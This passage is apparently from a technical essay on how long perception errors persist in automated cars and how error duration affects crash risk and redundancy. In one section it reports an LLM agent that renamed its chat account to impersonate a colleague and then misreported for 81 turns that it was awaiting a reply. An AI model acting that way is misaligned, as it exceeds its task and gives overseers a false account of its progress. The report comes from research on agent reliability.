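The model's main weakness is that it holds q constant, whereas a real detector may miss one obstacle intermittently and another continuously. Suppose half of the 720 misses in an hour are isolated and the other half come in runs of 600. A miss then follows a miss about 50% of the time, and an engineer who measured only this figure would use the second row of the table. That row predicts 0.7 long runs an hour, close to the true figure of 0.6, but the model puts their average duration at about half a second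 when it is actually 30 seconds. A safety engineer needs the distribution of error durations, which a single persistence figure cannot provide.

*PEM* (2023), a model of perception errors for testing automated vehicles in simulation, deals with part of this problem by using a separate Markov chain for each set of conditions, such as how much of an object is visible. Errors in perceiving a mostly hidden pedestrian can then last for a different length of time than errors in perceiving one in full view.

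### How long do misses last in driving data?

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, designed a tracker to account for such failures and tested it on KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car. In one recording, the detector followed a car for some time, lost it for three time steps and then found it again. They suggest that the detector lost the car because it was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light, conditions that would affect several scans in a row.

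Suppose the tracker gave the car a 99.9% probability of existing before the detector missed it three times in a row, and the detector misses real cars 5% of the time. If misses are independent, the probability of missing a real car three times in a row is only 1 in 8,000, so the tracker lowers the probability that the car exists to 11%. Motro and Ghosh compare this with a Markov chain that has the same 5% miss rate but in which about half of misses are followed by another. Three misses in a row are then much more likely for a real car, and the probability that it exists falls only to 87.5%. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tried, which is indirect evidence that real misses cluster.

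This gives only a rough idea of how long errors last in seconds. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) gives a closer estimate. It describes a system that uses driving video to track whether the car is approaching or inside road works. The system switched to its advisory state too early or too late by 2.7 seconds on average (median 1.3 seconds), and to its state for being inside the road works by 4.7 seconds on average. During that time, the car acts on the wrong state. At 20 outputs a second, 2.7 seconds would be 54 consecutive wrong outputs.

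The gap between the average and the median means that a few errors lasted much longer than the rest. In a two-state chain with an average of 2.7 seconds, the median would be about 1.9 seconds. The measured durations are more uneven than that, so a chain fitted to the average would probably underestimate how long the longest errors last. The figures do not measure error alone, because people can disagree about the exact frame in which road works begin.

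Some researchers now measure runs of misses directly. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small moving objects, reports each object's longest run of consecutive misses as a fraction of the time the object was present. This fraction is useful for comparing detectors, but engineers have to convert it to seconds before they can compare it with the tolerance time. The duration of misses is worth measuring separately because it affected collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection did in the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

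### Parts that carry an error forward

An error can also outlast the input that caused it if part of the system stores it. Even when Bishop drew every input to the reactor programs at random, about half the faults produced runs of failures that did not fit a constant failure rate. He traced these runs to faults that corrupted variables the program kept from one cycle to the next.

A car's tracker keeps a list of detected objects in memory. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. If the probability that one miss follows another is 0.95, two-thirds of all runs of misses reach nine, and the tracker loses a real object about 24 times an hour. The same rule can keep a false object on the list for several outputs after the detector stops reporting it.

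Memory can make a false detection last even longer. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes a system that combines an ordinary camera with an event camera, whose pixels each report changes in brightness. When the ordinary camera's detector loses a vehicle, the system fills the gap using events from where the vehicle was. If the original detection was false, background noise can supply enough events for the system to keep tracking a vehicle that doesn't exist, which turns a sporadic error into a continuous one.

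Trackers also calculate new quantities, such as speed, from earlier outputs. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception in automated cars, gives the example of a detector that repeatedly places an oncoming car slightly wrong. The tracker calculates a wrong speed from these positions, and the automated car turns left in front of traffic that is arriving sooner than predicted. One wrong position would do little harm, because the danger comes from a pattern of errors across frames. The detector works on one frame at a time, so tests of individual frames do not directly measure how often the pattern occurs.

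Radiation or a hardware fault can also cause lasting errors by flipping a bit in a computer's memory. The next camera image overwrites a flipped bit in the previous one within 50 milliseconds, but if the bit is in one of the network's weights, the numbers that training produced, the network uses the wrong weight for every output until the system reloads it. The damage may be harmless, or it may make the network wrong on many different scenes. Reloading the weights ends this kind of error but doesn't correct errors that come from training.

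### Language-model agents and their own mistakes

A language-model agent carries out a task in many steps, and at each step it normally reads a record of what it has done so far, so a mistake becomes part of the next input. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for an answer.

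Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault that led to the failure typically arose 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents correct an early mistake.

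*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of earlier mistakes with a simple task. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

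One error makes the total wrong from then on, even if every later addition is right. To test whether an error also makes new errors more likely, Sinha and colleagues judged each addition separately, starting from the total the model had last reported. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model became, an effect they call self-conditioning.

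Even models with over 200 billion parameters got worse as the share of errors in their history rose, although they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when that history had no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

When Qwen3 models used a "thinking" mode to reason before each answer, their accuracy stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Removing older turns from the history also helped models not using this mode. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, because the checks filled the context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

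*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also suggests that a model is most vulnerable in the information it carries from step to step. Inserting blocks of text into the conversation disrupted a counter that the model had to update at every step far more than it disrupted the work within each step.

Thinking helps less when the model has to read an earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong draft solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming, and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of difficult competition problems, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, lost at most about six points on problems of this kind. Many models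 did worse even when told that the draft was wrong, and on a number puzzle their new solutions resembled the draft in structure. In a redundant system, a second model that reads the first model's answer before giving its own may therefore be more likely to make the same mistake.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of realistic work. For software engineering and computer use, they had labels that marked every step as right or wrong. These labels give both probabilities that a two-state chain needs.

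| | Wrong after a right step | Wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

For computer use, a chain with these values is wrong on 11% of steps in the long run. Of its runs of consecutive wrong steps, 11% last at least five steps. If errors were independent at the same overall rate, 0.016% would.

Part of this clustering may come from differences between tasks. An agent makes many mistakes on a task that is too hard for it, so pooling hard and easy tasks makes errors look clustered even if no error causes another. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues avoids this problem because they changed only the history. Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, which suggests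 that many errors do follow from earlier ones.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) infers that agents' errors are correlated because success rates fall faster with task length than they would if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate. This inference is weaker than it looks, because at the same error rate, clustering makes an error-free run more likely (94% with clustering and 37% without, for the camera channel). A faster fall suggests that the error rate rises during the task, which self-conditioning could cause.

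New information from outside often ends an agent's error. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that had made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time in software engineering but only 19% of the time in computer use. They attribute the difference to feedback. When a program fails a test, the error message changes the agent's next input, much as a new viewing angle changes a camera's picture. The agent waiting for Alex Turner got no such message, so each turn began with almost the same record as the one before.

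## How long must an error last to cause an accident?

A car that at first fails to detect an obstacle can still avoid it by detecting it later, as long as it has room to stop. Engineers can calculate the tolerance time, which is how long the error can last without causing an accident, from the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle, its braking and its reaction time. The tolerance time also depends on what other road users are doing, so a two-second error that is harmless at one moment may be fatal at another.

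### The time left to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle that comes into view at distance d. Braking to a halt at deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres. The car also covers vr metres during its reaction time r, which runs from the first correct output to the moment the brakes take hold. It can spend the rest of the distance acting on wrong outputs, so

tolerance time = d/v − v/(2a) − r

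At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road needs 17.4 metres to stop, plus 5 metres for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If the obstacle comes into view 80 metres away, the car has 57.6 metres, or about 3.5 seconds, in which to detect it. At 20 outputs a second, it could tolerate 69 misses in a row. The tolerance time would be only half a second, as in the earlier example with two channels, if the obstacle appeared about 31 metres away, perhaps from behind a bend.

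The table gives the tolerance time for an obstacle that appears at 80 metres, with braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.8 s | 8.3 s |
| 60 km/h | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| 90 km/h | 1.3 s | none |
| 120 km/h | 0.02 s | none |

Where the table shows "none", the car can't stop in time even if every output is right.

An error can last longer without causing an accident if the car can steer around the obstacle instead of braking. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculate the sideways acceleration a car needs to do this. Moving 2.3 metres to the side, enough for two ordinary cars to pass with half a metre to spare, takes about 1.1 seconds at 4 m/s². At 120 km/h the car covers 36 metres in that time, but it needs 69 metres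 to brake to a halt. If the next lane is free, the tolerance time on a dry road therefore rises from 0.02 seconds to about one second.

An error that ends within the tolerance time can still force the car to brake hard. In the 60 km/h example, a car that detects the obstacle immediately can stop by braking at 1.9 m/s². After a two-second error it has to brake at 3.3 m/s², and after a three-second error at 5.6 m/s². Kaul and colleagues consider braking at up to 2 m/s² comfortable and braking above 6 m/s² an emergency.

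Automotive engineers use a related quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), which follows the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, describes it as the time a system has to reach a safe state before a failure becomes critical. This interval includes the system's response, whereas the tolerance time covers only the wrong outputs. In the 60 km/h example, the brakes must take hold within 3.8 seconds, and subtracting the reaction time leaves 3.5 seconds for the error. A car that relies on a fallback channel must notice the failure, choose the right channel and complete the switch within the interval.

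The paper assigns one tolerance time to each safety goal. A single value is harder to justify for a missed obstacle, because the tolerance times in the table range from almost nine seconds to zero. An engineer who needs a single value has to use the shortest tolerance time the car will encounter, or limit the car's speed so that very short ones don't occur.

### Why most errors do no harm

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind another, with its cruise control set to 130 km/h. Its detector loses the car in front, and it starts to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the car in front keeps a steady speed, the error can last 3.7 seconds before a collision becomes unavoidable. If the car in front brakes hard at the moment the detector loses it, the limit is about 0.4 seconds, even if the following car doesn't accelerate. If the car in front is doing 140 km/h and holds that speed, the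 two will not collide however long the error lasts.

Kaul and colleagues measured how often errors matter by running three perception systems on two large collections of recorded driving. For each missed object, they calculated how hard the car would have had to brake, and for each false detection, how much speed the car would have lost. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because their calculation ignores lanes and counts any object the car could physically reach. In one collection, about 90% of the missed cars that appeared to require hard braking were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side.

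Even very long errors can look harmless in such recordings. One system missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The braking needed to avoid it peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s² and then fell to zero as both vehicles came to a stop. But the recorded car slowed down regardless of what this system detected. A car that relied on the system might have kept its speed, and the braking it needed would then have kept rising. Recordings are useful for picking out errors that deserve a closer look, as Kaul and colleagues recommend, but they can't show what happens when a car acts on an error.

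The danger of a false alarm depends mainly on the traffic behind. In another recording, a non-existent object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Avoiding it never required more than gentle braking, but the lost speed added up to 26 km/h. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) considered a false alarm that makes a car travelling at 130 km/h on a German motorway brake hard for one second. They calculated that this would cause a severe rear-end collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away, about half a second's driving. They concluded that false alarms mattered much less than misses in this traffic and left false alarms out of the rest of their analysis.

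### Simulations that vary the length of the error

In 2020, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* directly tested the effect of an error's duration. The experimenters connected Apollo, an open-source driving program, to a simulator and replaced its perception with a list of the true objects, from which they could delete entries. The simulated car came up behind another vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red light. A two-state Markov chain determined when the other vehicle disappeared from the list. The experimenters varied the share of time that vehicle was on the list and the average length of each state, up to ten seconds, and ran each setting at least 30 times.

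More frequent detection prevented more collisions until the car detected the other vehicle about 75% of the time, after which further improvement made no difference. The longest gap without a detection had a much stronger effect. A car that rarely detected the other vehicle could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

Short errors were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. In this test, the car detected the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the detection as a new object. Each time, it lost the earlier positions it needed to calculate the pedestrian's speed. When this happened in about half of the frames, the car couldn't predict that the pedestrian would step into its path, and it did not brake. The speed estimate was wrong for much longer than any single tracking error lasted, so engineers need to measure how long errors last in the output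 the car acts on.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake. Without inserted errors, the car had no collisions in motorway traffic. When the vehicle in front disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the motorway runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The study was about attacks that deceive a lidar, but it inserted the errors directly into the detector's output, so the results also apply to errors with other causes.

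False obstacles took even less time to have an effect. They triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, usually when the obstacle had existed for less than 0.3 seconds. The braking caused no collisions, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the headway, the time gap between one car and the next, fell below 1.2 seconds. Both limits apply to one simple controller and would change if it waited longer before braking.

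*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics to cover cases that a simulation might miss. It also models missed detections as a Markov chain, and derives a condition that keeps the car's average squared deviation from its intended position within bounds. In a simplified version, the deviation grows exponentially at rate g while the detector misses the car in front, and shrinks while it detects it. The average squared deviation then stays bounded only if the average gap in detection is shorter than 1/(2g), however rare gaps are. If the deviation doubles every two seconds during a gap, this limit is about 1.4 seconds. Even when the average is bounded, one unusually long gap can still cause a collision.

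### From missed frames to crashes

In 2021, *The missing link* showed how to derive a crash rate from a test on single frames. The method identifies the sequences of errors that would be dangerous in a given situation, then calculates how often the detector would produce them.

In the worked example, an automated car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. It normally begins to brake gently about 35 metres away. The worst place for it to lose track of the stopped car is 19.65 metres away, when it has slowed to about 28 km/h. If it then accelerates as if the road were clear, after 0.48 seconds, or five frames, even its hardest braking won't prevent a collision. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 misses, or 1.4 seconds. The example assumes weak brakes (2.86 m/s²), and stronger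 ones would allow a longer error.

To estimate how often this would happen, the researchers ran the detector on 1,546 frames with a car ahead. It missed the car in 5.2% of ordinary scenes and 4.5% of crowded ones, or 6.7% and 11% after allowing for sampling error. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, at least 14 occur in about one ordinary approach in 87,000 and one crowded approach in 490. Across both kinds of scene, the rate is at most about one approach in 10,000. With a stopped car every 500 metres, as the study assumes, that would be one crash in about 5,000 kilometres.

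The study's estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that any 14 misses cause a crash, even if they are scattered over the approach. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the total, mainly because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames and so had to allow for a large sampling error.

The assumption that frames are independent makes the estimate far too optimistic. With the same 6.7% miss rate but a 90% chance that one miss follows another, 14 misses in a row would occur in about one approach in 12. The researchers acknowledge that misses are not independent for unusual cars, which the detector will probably keep missing once it has missed them. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like this, these cars alone would cause ten times as many crashes as the study's estimate for all cars. The researchers suggest calculating the risk separately for different causes of misses. For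 example, rain may disturb each frame independently, while a poorly reflecting car body affects every frame.

### From errors per hour to collisions per hour

Oboril and colleagues calculated the collision rate by multiplying the hourly rate of severe perception errors by the probability that the traffic situation is dangerous at the time. They estimated that probability from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. A situation counted as dangerous for a car if the car in front was braking, or if the car behind was closing in fast enough to reach it within five seconds. Situations were dangerous 19.9% of the time, so about one severe error in five could lead to a collision. A car could have only one severe error in 200,000 hours if it were to drive a million hours between severe collisions, which is almost eight times as long as they estimated for human drivers on these motorways.

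Oboril and colleagues then applied the model to a lidar detector built for research. In 84 minutes of recordings, it had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted every frame as a separate error, which gave 12.1 errors an hour and a collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error would have given a collision about every 2.3 hours. Neither figure is realistic for a commercial car, partly because they assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still, but the result changes almost sixfold depending on how one treats duration. They acknowledge this problem and planned to include duration in later work.

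*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Oboril, Buerkle, Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models hazards that last for a random time. The car initially overlooks some of them, for an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds depending on speed and road type. In the model, the length of this delay had a negligible effect on the accident rate. The probability of overlooking a hazard had a much larger effect, as did mistakes by the part of the car that decides how to drive.

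This result follows largely from the model's assumptions, so it does not contradict the simulations. In the model, the car detects every overlooked hazard after a short delay, and in most of the calculations it can't crash until the delay is over. The model therefore leaves out the most dangerous kind of error, which lasts until the collision.

### The same failure with and without a threat

Aviation engineers judge how serious a failure is by the circumstances in which it occurs. Cima and colleagues did this for two versions of a camera system that detects other aircraft, one that advises a pilot and one that is part of an aircraft that flies itself. They rated each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, depending on whether the system reports the failure and whether another aircraft is on a collision course.

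| Total loss of traffic detection | With a pilot | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Reported, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unreported, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Unreported, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The camera system fails in the same way in all four cases, but the consequences differ. A pilot who knows about the loss can look out of the window, and even one who doesn't may notice the other aircraft in time. Cima and colleagues therefore rate an unreported loss as one step less severe for a piloted aircraft than for an autonomous one. This assumes that pilots stay as watchful as they would be without the system. If they come to rely on it, the ratings for piloted aircraft are too low.

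An unreported loss on an autonomous aircraft is hazardous even with no other aircraft nearby, because the aircraft is then "one external event" away from catastrophe. The longer the loss lasts, the more likely that event is to occur during it. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft on a collision course appears once in 100 flight hours. The chance that one appears is about 3 in a million during a one-second loss and 2% during a two-hour loss. The tolerance time in this case starts when the other aircraft appears, and the system is already failing by then.

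### When one scene causes both the error and the danger

The 2% figure assumes that other aircraft are no more likely to appear during a loss than at any other time. Oboril and colleagues make the same assumption about perception errors and dangerous traffic, and Törngren and colleagues say the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 does too. The assumption is reasonable for a broken wire, because a wire is no more likely to break in front of a truck than on an empty road. It is much less reasonable for a limitation of a learned component. A detector that can't recognise overturned trucks fails exactly when one is blocking the road. Törngren and colleagues conclude that the standard's method is not sufficient for such limitations.

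How much assuming independence can underestimate the risk depends on how common the dangerous situation is. Suppose a detector is wrong 1% of the time and the situation is dangerous 20% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide 0.2% of the time. At worst, every error occurs in a dangerous situation, and they coincide 1% of the time, five times as often. For the motorway traffic that Oboril and colleagues studied, assuming independence can therefore make the estimated collision rate at most about five times too low. But if the detector is still wrong 1% of the time, and the dangerous situation occurs only 0.01% of the time but the detector always fails on it, the two coincide 100 times as often as they would if they were independent.

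Errors may also be less likely in dangerous situations. The object a car is about to hit is usually close, and Oboril and colleagues note that detectors are more likely to miss distant objects. Assuming that errors are independent of how dangerous the situation is may therefore overestimate the risk from common hazards, such as a car directly ahead.

An error can also create the danger. The car in *The missing link* was already slowing safely when it lost sight of the stopped car and accelerated towards it. Popov and colleagues point out that hazardous surroundings may be harder to perceive and that perception errors may create hazardous conditions, but their model includes neither effect.

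Engineers can avoid assuming independence by measuring the error rate in the dangerous situation itself. *The missing link* does this by testing the detector only on frames with a car ahead. It also accounts for conditions that often occur together, such as poor visibility in rain and a slippery road. But test data contain few examples of rare situations, as with the 67 crowded frames, and may not include an overturned truck at all.

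## How does the chance of a combined failure grow?

The longer one channel stays wrong, the more time there is for the other to go wrong too. The combined failure also tends to last longer, so it is more likely to outlast the tolerance time. If the channels fail independently, engineers can calculate both effects from each channel's error rate and how long its errors last.

### Errors that overlap by chance

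Suppose channel 1 makes λ₁ errors an hour, which last τ₁ hours on average, and channel 2 makes λ₂ errors an hour, which last τ₂ hours on average. Channel 1 is then wrong for a fraction λ₁τ₁ of the time. If channel 2's errors begin at random moments, the same fraction of them begin while channel 1 is already wrong, which happens λ₂ × λ₁τ₁ times an hour. Combined failures in which channel 2 goes wrong first begin λ₁ × λ₂τ₂ times an hour. Adding the two gives

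rate of combined failures = λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂)

Physicists use the same formula to predict how often two particle detectors will signal at the same time by chance. Teaching slides from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, treat one detector's pulses as targets and the other's as darts. A dart hits if the two pulses overlap at all, so each target's width is the sum of the two pulse lengths. Two detectors that each produce 100 random pulses a second, each 50 nanoseconds long, coincide about once every 1,000 seconds.

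The formula is accurate as long as each channel is right nearly all the time. *Algorithms for Treating Redundancy in Repairable and Non-Repairable Systems* (Campbell, Longsine and Atkins, 1993) derives an exact version. In one of its examples, the first part runs for 50 hours on average before it fails and takes 3 hours to repair, and the second runs for 100 hours and takes 5. The exact average time between combined failures is 694 hours, and the simple formula gives 625. This 10% error is acceptable here, and it is smaller for channels that are wrong less than 5% of the time.

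A combined failure ends as soon as either channel is right again. If error durations follow an exponential distribution, channel 1 recovers at a rate of 1/τ₁ and channel 2 at a rate of 1/τ₂. The average combined failure then lasts τ₁τ₂/(τ₁ + τ₂), which is half the duration of a single error if both channels have the same τ. The share of combined failures that outlast a tolerance time θ is exp(−θ(1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂)), so

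rate of harmful combined failures = λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂) × exp(−θ(1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂))

The table shows this for two channels with equal error durations and a tolerance time of half a second. Every row has the same number of errors per hour, and the values in the second and fourth columns are multiples of those in the first row.

| Average error duration | Combined failures | Share that outlast 0.5 s | Harmful combined failures |
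|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 | 0.005% | 1 |
| 0.25 s | 2.5 | 1.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 s | 5 | 14% | 15,000 |
| 1 s | 10 | 37% | 81,000 |
| 5 s | 50 | 82% | 900,000 |
| 60 s | 600 | 98% | 13 million |

Lengthening the errors from 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds makes harmful combined failures about 900,000 times as frequent, because combined failures become 50 times as frequent and each is 18,000 times as likely to outlast the tolerance time. Once nearly all combined failures outlast the tolerance time, the harmful rate grows roughly in proportion to error duration. The formula treats time as continuous, although an error of 0.1 seconds lasts only two outputs in the two-channel vehicle. Counting output by output gives an even steeper rise.

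In this table, a channel whose errors last longer is also wrong for more of the time. Duration has a different effect if the channel's accuracy stays the same. If each channel of the two-channel vehicle misses an obstacle 1% of the time, both miss it 0.01% of the time, or 0.36 seconds per hour with an obstacle constantly in view. When misses last 0.1 seconds on average, there are about seven short overlaps per hour, and one longer than half a second occurs only about once in 3,000 hours. When misses average one second, an overlap that long occurs about once in 4 hours. When they average 5 seconds, it occurs less often, about once in 8.5 hours, because longer misses must also be fewer if accuracy is constant.

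The average duration is enough to calculate how often combined failures begin, but not how many are harmful. Suppose 99% of a channel's errors last 0.05 seconds on average and the remaining 1% last 5 seconds on average. The overall average is about 0.1 seconds, as in the first row of the table, but two such channels would have about 90 times as many harmful combined failures as that row gives. Almost all of them would come from long errors that overlap.

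### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, an Intel paper (Weast, 2020), argues for redundancy using the example of a car like Mobileye's, which has one sensing channel with cameras and another with radar and lidar. Each channel goes 10,000 hours on average between failures that matter for safety. Since both would have to fail "at exactly the same time" to endanger the car, Weast multiplies the two failure rates and concludes that this will happen once in 100 million hours. The argument is appealing because a manufacturer can test a channel for 10,000 hours but can't test a car for 100 million.

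However, multiplying two rates per hour gives a number per hour squared, which must be multiplied by a length of time to give a rate. If that time is left out, the result depends on the unit chosen. The same two rates give one combined failure in 100 million hours when expressed per hour, one in 6 billion hours when expressed per minute, and one in about 4 million hours when expressed per day.

In the overlap formula, the missing time is the sum of the two error durations. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, the formula gives the following results.

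| Average error duration | Combined failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 180 billion hours |
| 1 minute | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 billion hours |
| 30 minutes | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 million hours |
| 100 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 hours |

Weast's figure is therefore correct if errors last half an hour on average. If they last one second, it greatly overstates how often combined failures occur. Weast gives mud on a camera lens as an example of a sensing failure, and mud can stay there all day. Suppose the camera channel's failures last eight hours and the other channel's failures last one second. Combined failures then occur about once in 12.5 million hours, eight times as often as Weast calculates. Since the formula adds the two durations, a channel that recovers quickly cannot make up for one that recovers slowly.

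A more generous reading of the argument avoids the problem with units. Weast counts only failures that stop the car from responding properly to a dangerous situation, so we can use the probability that a channel fails in each such situation. If the channels fail independently, these probabilities can be multiplied. With one dangerous situation an hour, each channel fails in one situation in 10,000. Both then fail together in one situation in 100 million, or once in 100 million hours, as Weast says.

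The rate of combined failure also depends on how many encounters the failures are spread over. If the car has ten encounters an hour and each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, each channel fails in one encounter in 100,000, and both fail together once in a billion hours. If both channels' failures all occur in the same rare situation, which the car meets once in 50 hours, the same failure rate means that each channel fails in one of every 200 such encounters. Both then fail together once in 2 million hours. Redundancy therefore protects less when failures are concentrated in a few difficult situations, even if the channels fail independently within each encounter.

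### Failures that last for the rest of the trip

If channels recover, combined failures begin at a steady rate. The probability that at least one has occurred by time T is about λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂)T, as long as this number is small, so doubling the driving time doubles the risk. If channels never recover, the risk grows faster. By time T, each of two equal channels has failed with probability about λT, and both have failed with probability about (λT)², so doubling the driving time quadruples the risk.

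The table gives the probability of at least one combined failure for two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours.

| Operating time | Errors last 1 second | Errors last 1 hour | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 hours | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% |
| 10,000 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 40% |

The two formulas agree when errors last for half the trip on average. A failure without recovery lasts until the end of the trip, so if it begins at a random moment, it lasts for half the trip on average. The formula without recovery is therefore the overlap formula with an error duration that grows with the length of the trip.

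With repairs, the pair of parts in the example by Campbell and colleagues runs for 694 hours on average before both are down. If nobody repairs either part until both have failed, their formula gives only 117 hours.

In the NASA tutorial *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Butler and Johnson (1995) apply the same reasoning to three flight computers that vote. If each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the vote fails on about 3 in a million 10-hour flights, but on about 300 in a million 100-hour flights. They also calculate that replacing a failed computer with a spare within about 10 seconds reduces the probability of failure on a 10-hour flight to about 4 in a billion, nearly 700 times less. The remaining risk comes from a second computer failing during those 10 seconds and from further failures after the system has used its only spare.

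These calculations assume that every flight begins with all the computers working, which is false if one of them has a latent failure. Suppose a backup channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and nobody notices a failure until technicians inspect the channel, which they do every 1,000 hours. The probability that the backup has failed is almost 10% just before an inspection and averages about 5% over the interval. If the main channel also fails once in 10,000 hours, about one in 20 of its failures will happen while the backup isn't working, so the rate of combined failures is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. If someone noticed and repaired each backup failure within an hour, and the main channel recovered within seconds, the rate would be about 10⁻⁸ an hour, or 500 times lower.

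Aviation rules use exposure time to limit this risk. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance for its 2024 rule, defines it as the time between when a part was last known to be working and when it will next be known to be working. The rule limits the likelihood of catastrophic combinations of two failures if either could stay latent for more than one flight. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft that a latent failure could leave one failure away from catastrophe.

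According to MathPages, a website on mathematics and engineering, the latent part's failure rate multiplied by its exposure time must be below 1 in 1,000, and the other failure must have a probability below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A part that fails once in 10,000 hours would therefore need a check at least every 10 hours, while one that fails once in a million hours could go 1,000 hours between checks.

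Inspections work less well for a weakness that comes from training. Suppose a car's lidar network has never been able to detect overturned trucks, but its camera network has detected every one the car has encountered so far. The lidar network's failure is latent and has been present since the car left the factory. A technician who tests the hardware will find nothing wrong, so the exposure time has no clear end. It continues until someone compares the two channels' records and retrains the lidar network, or until the camera network also misses an overturned truck.

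### A cause that both channels share

The calculation so far assumes that the channels fail together only by chance. Suppose instead that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that makes both channels fail at once. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, these shared causes add 10⁻⁶ combined failures an hour. That is about 180,000 times the rate of chance overlaps if errors last a second, and 50 times the rate if they last an hour. Chance overlaps become more frequent than shared-cause failures only if errors last more than about 50 hours.

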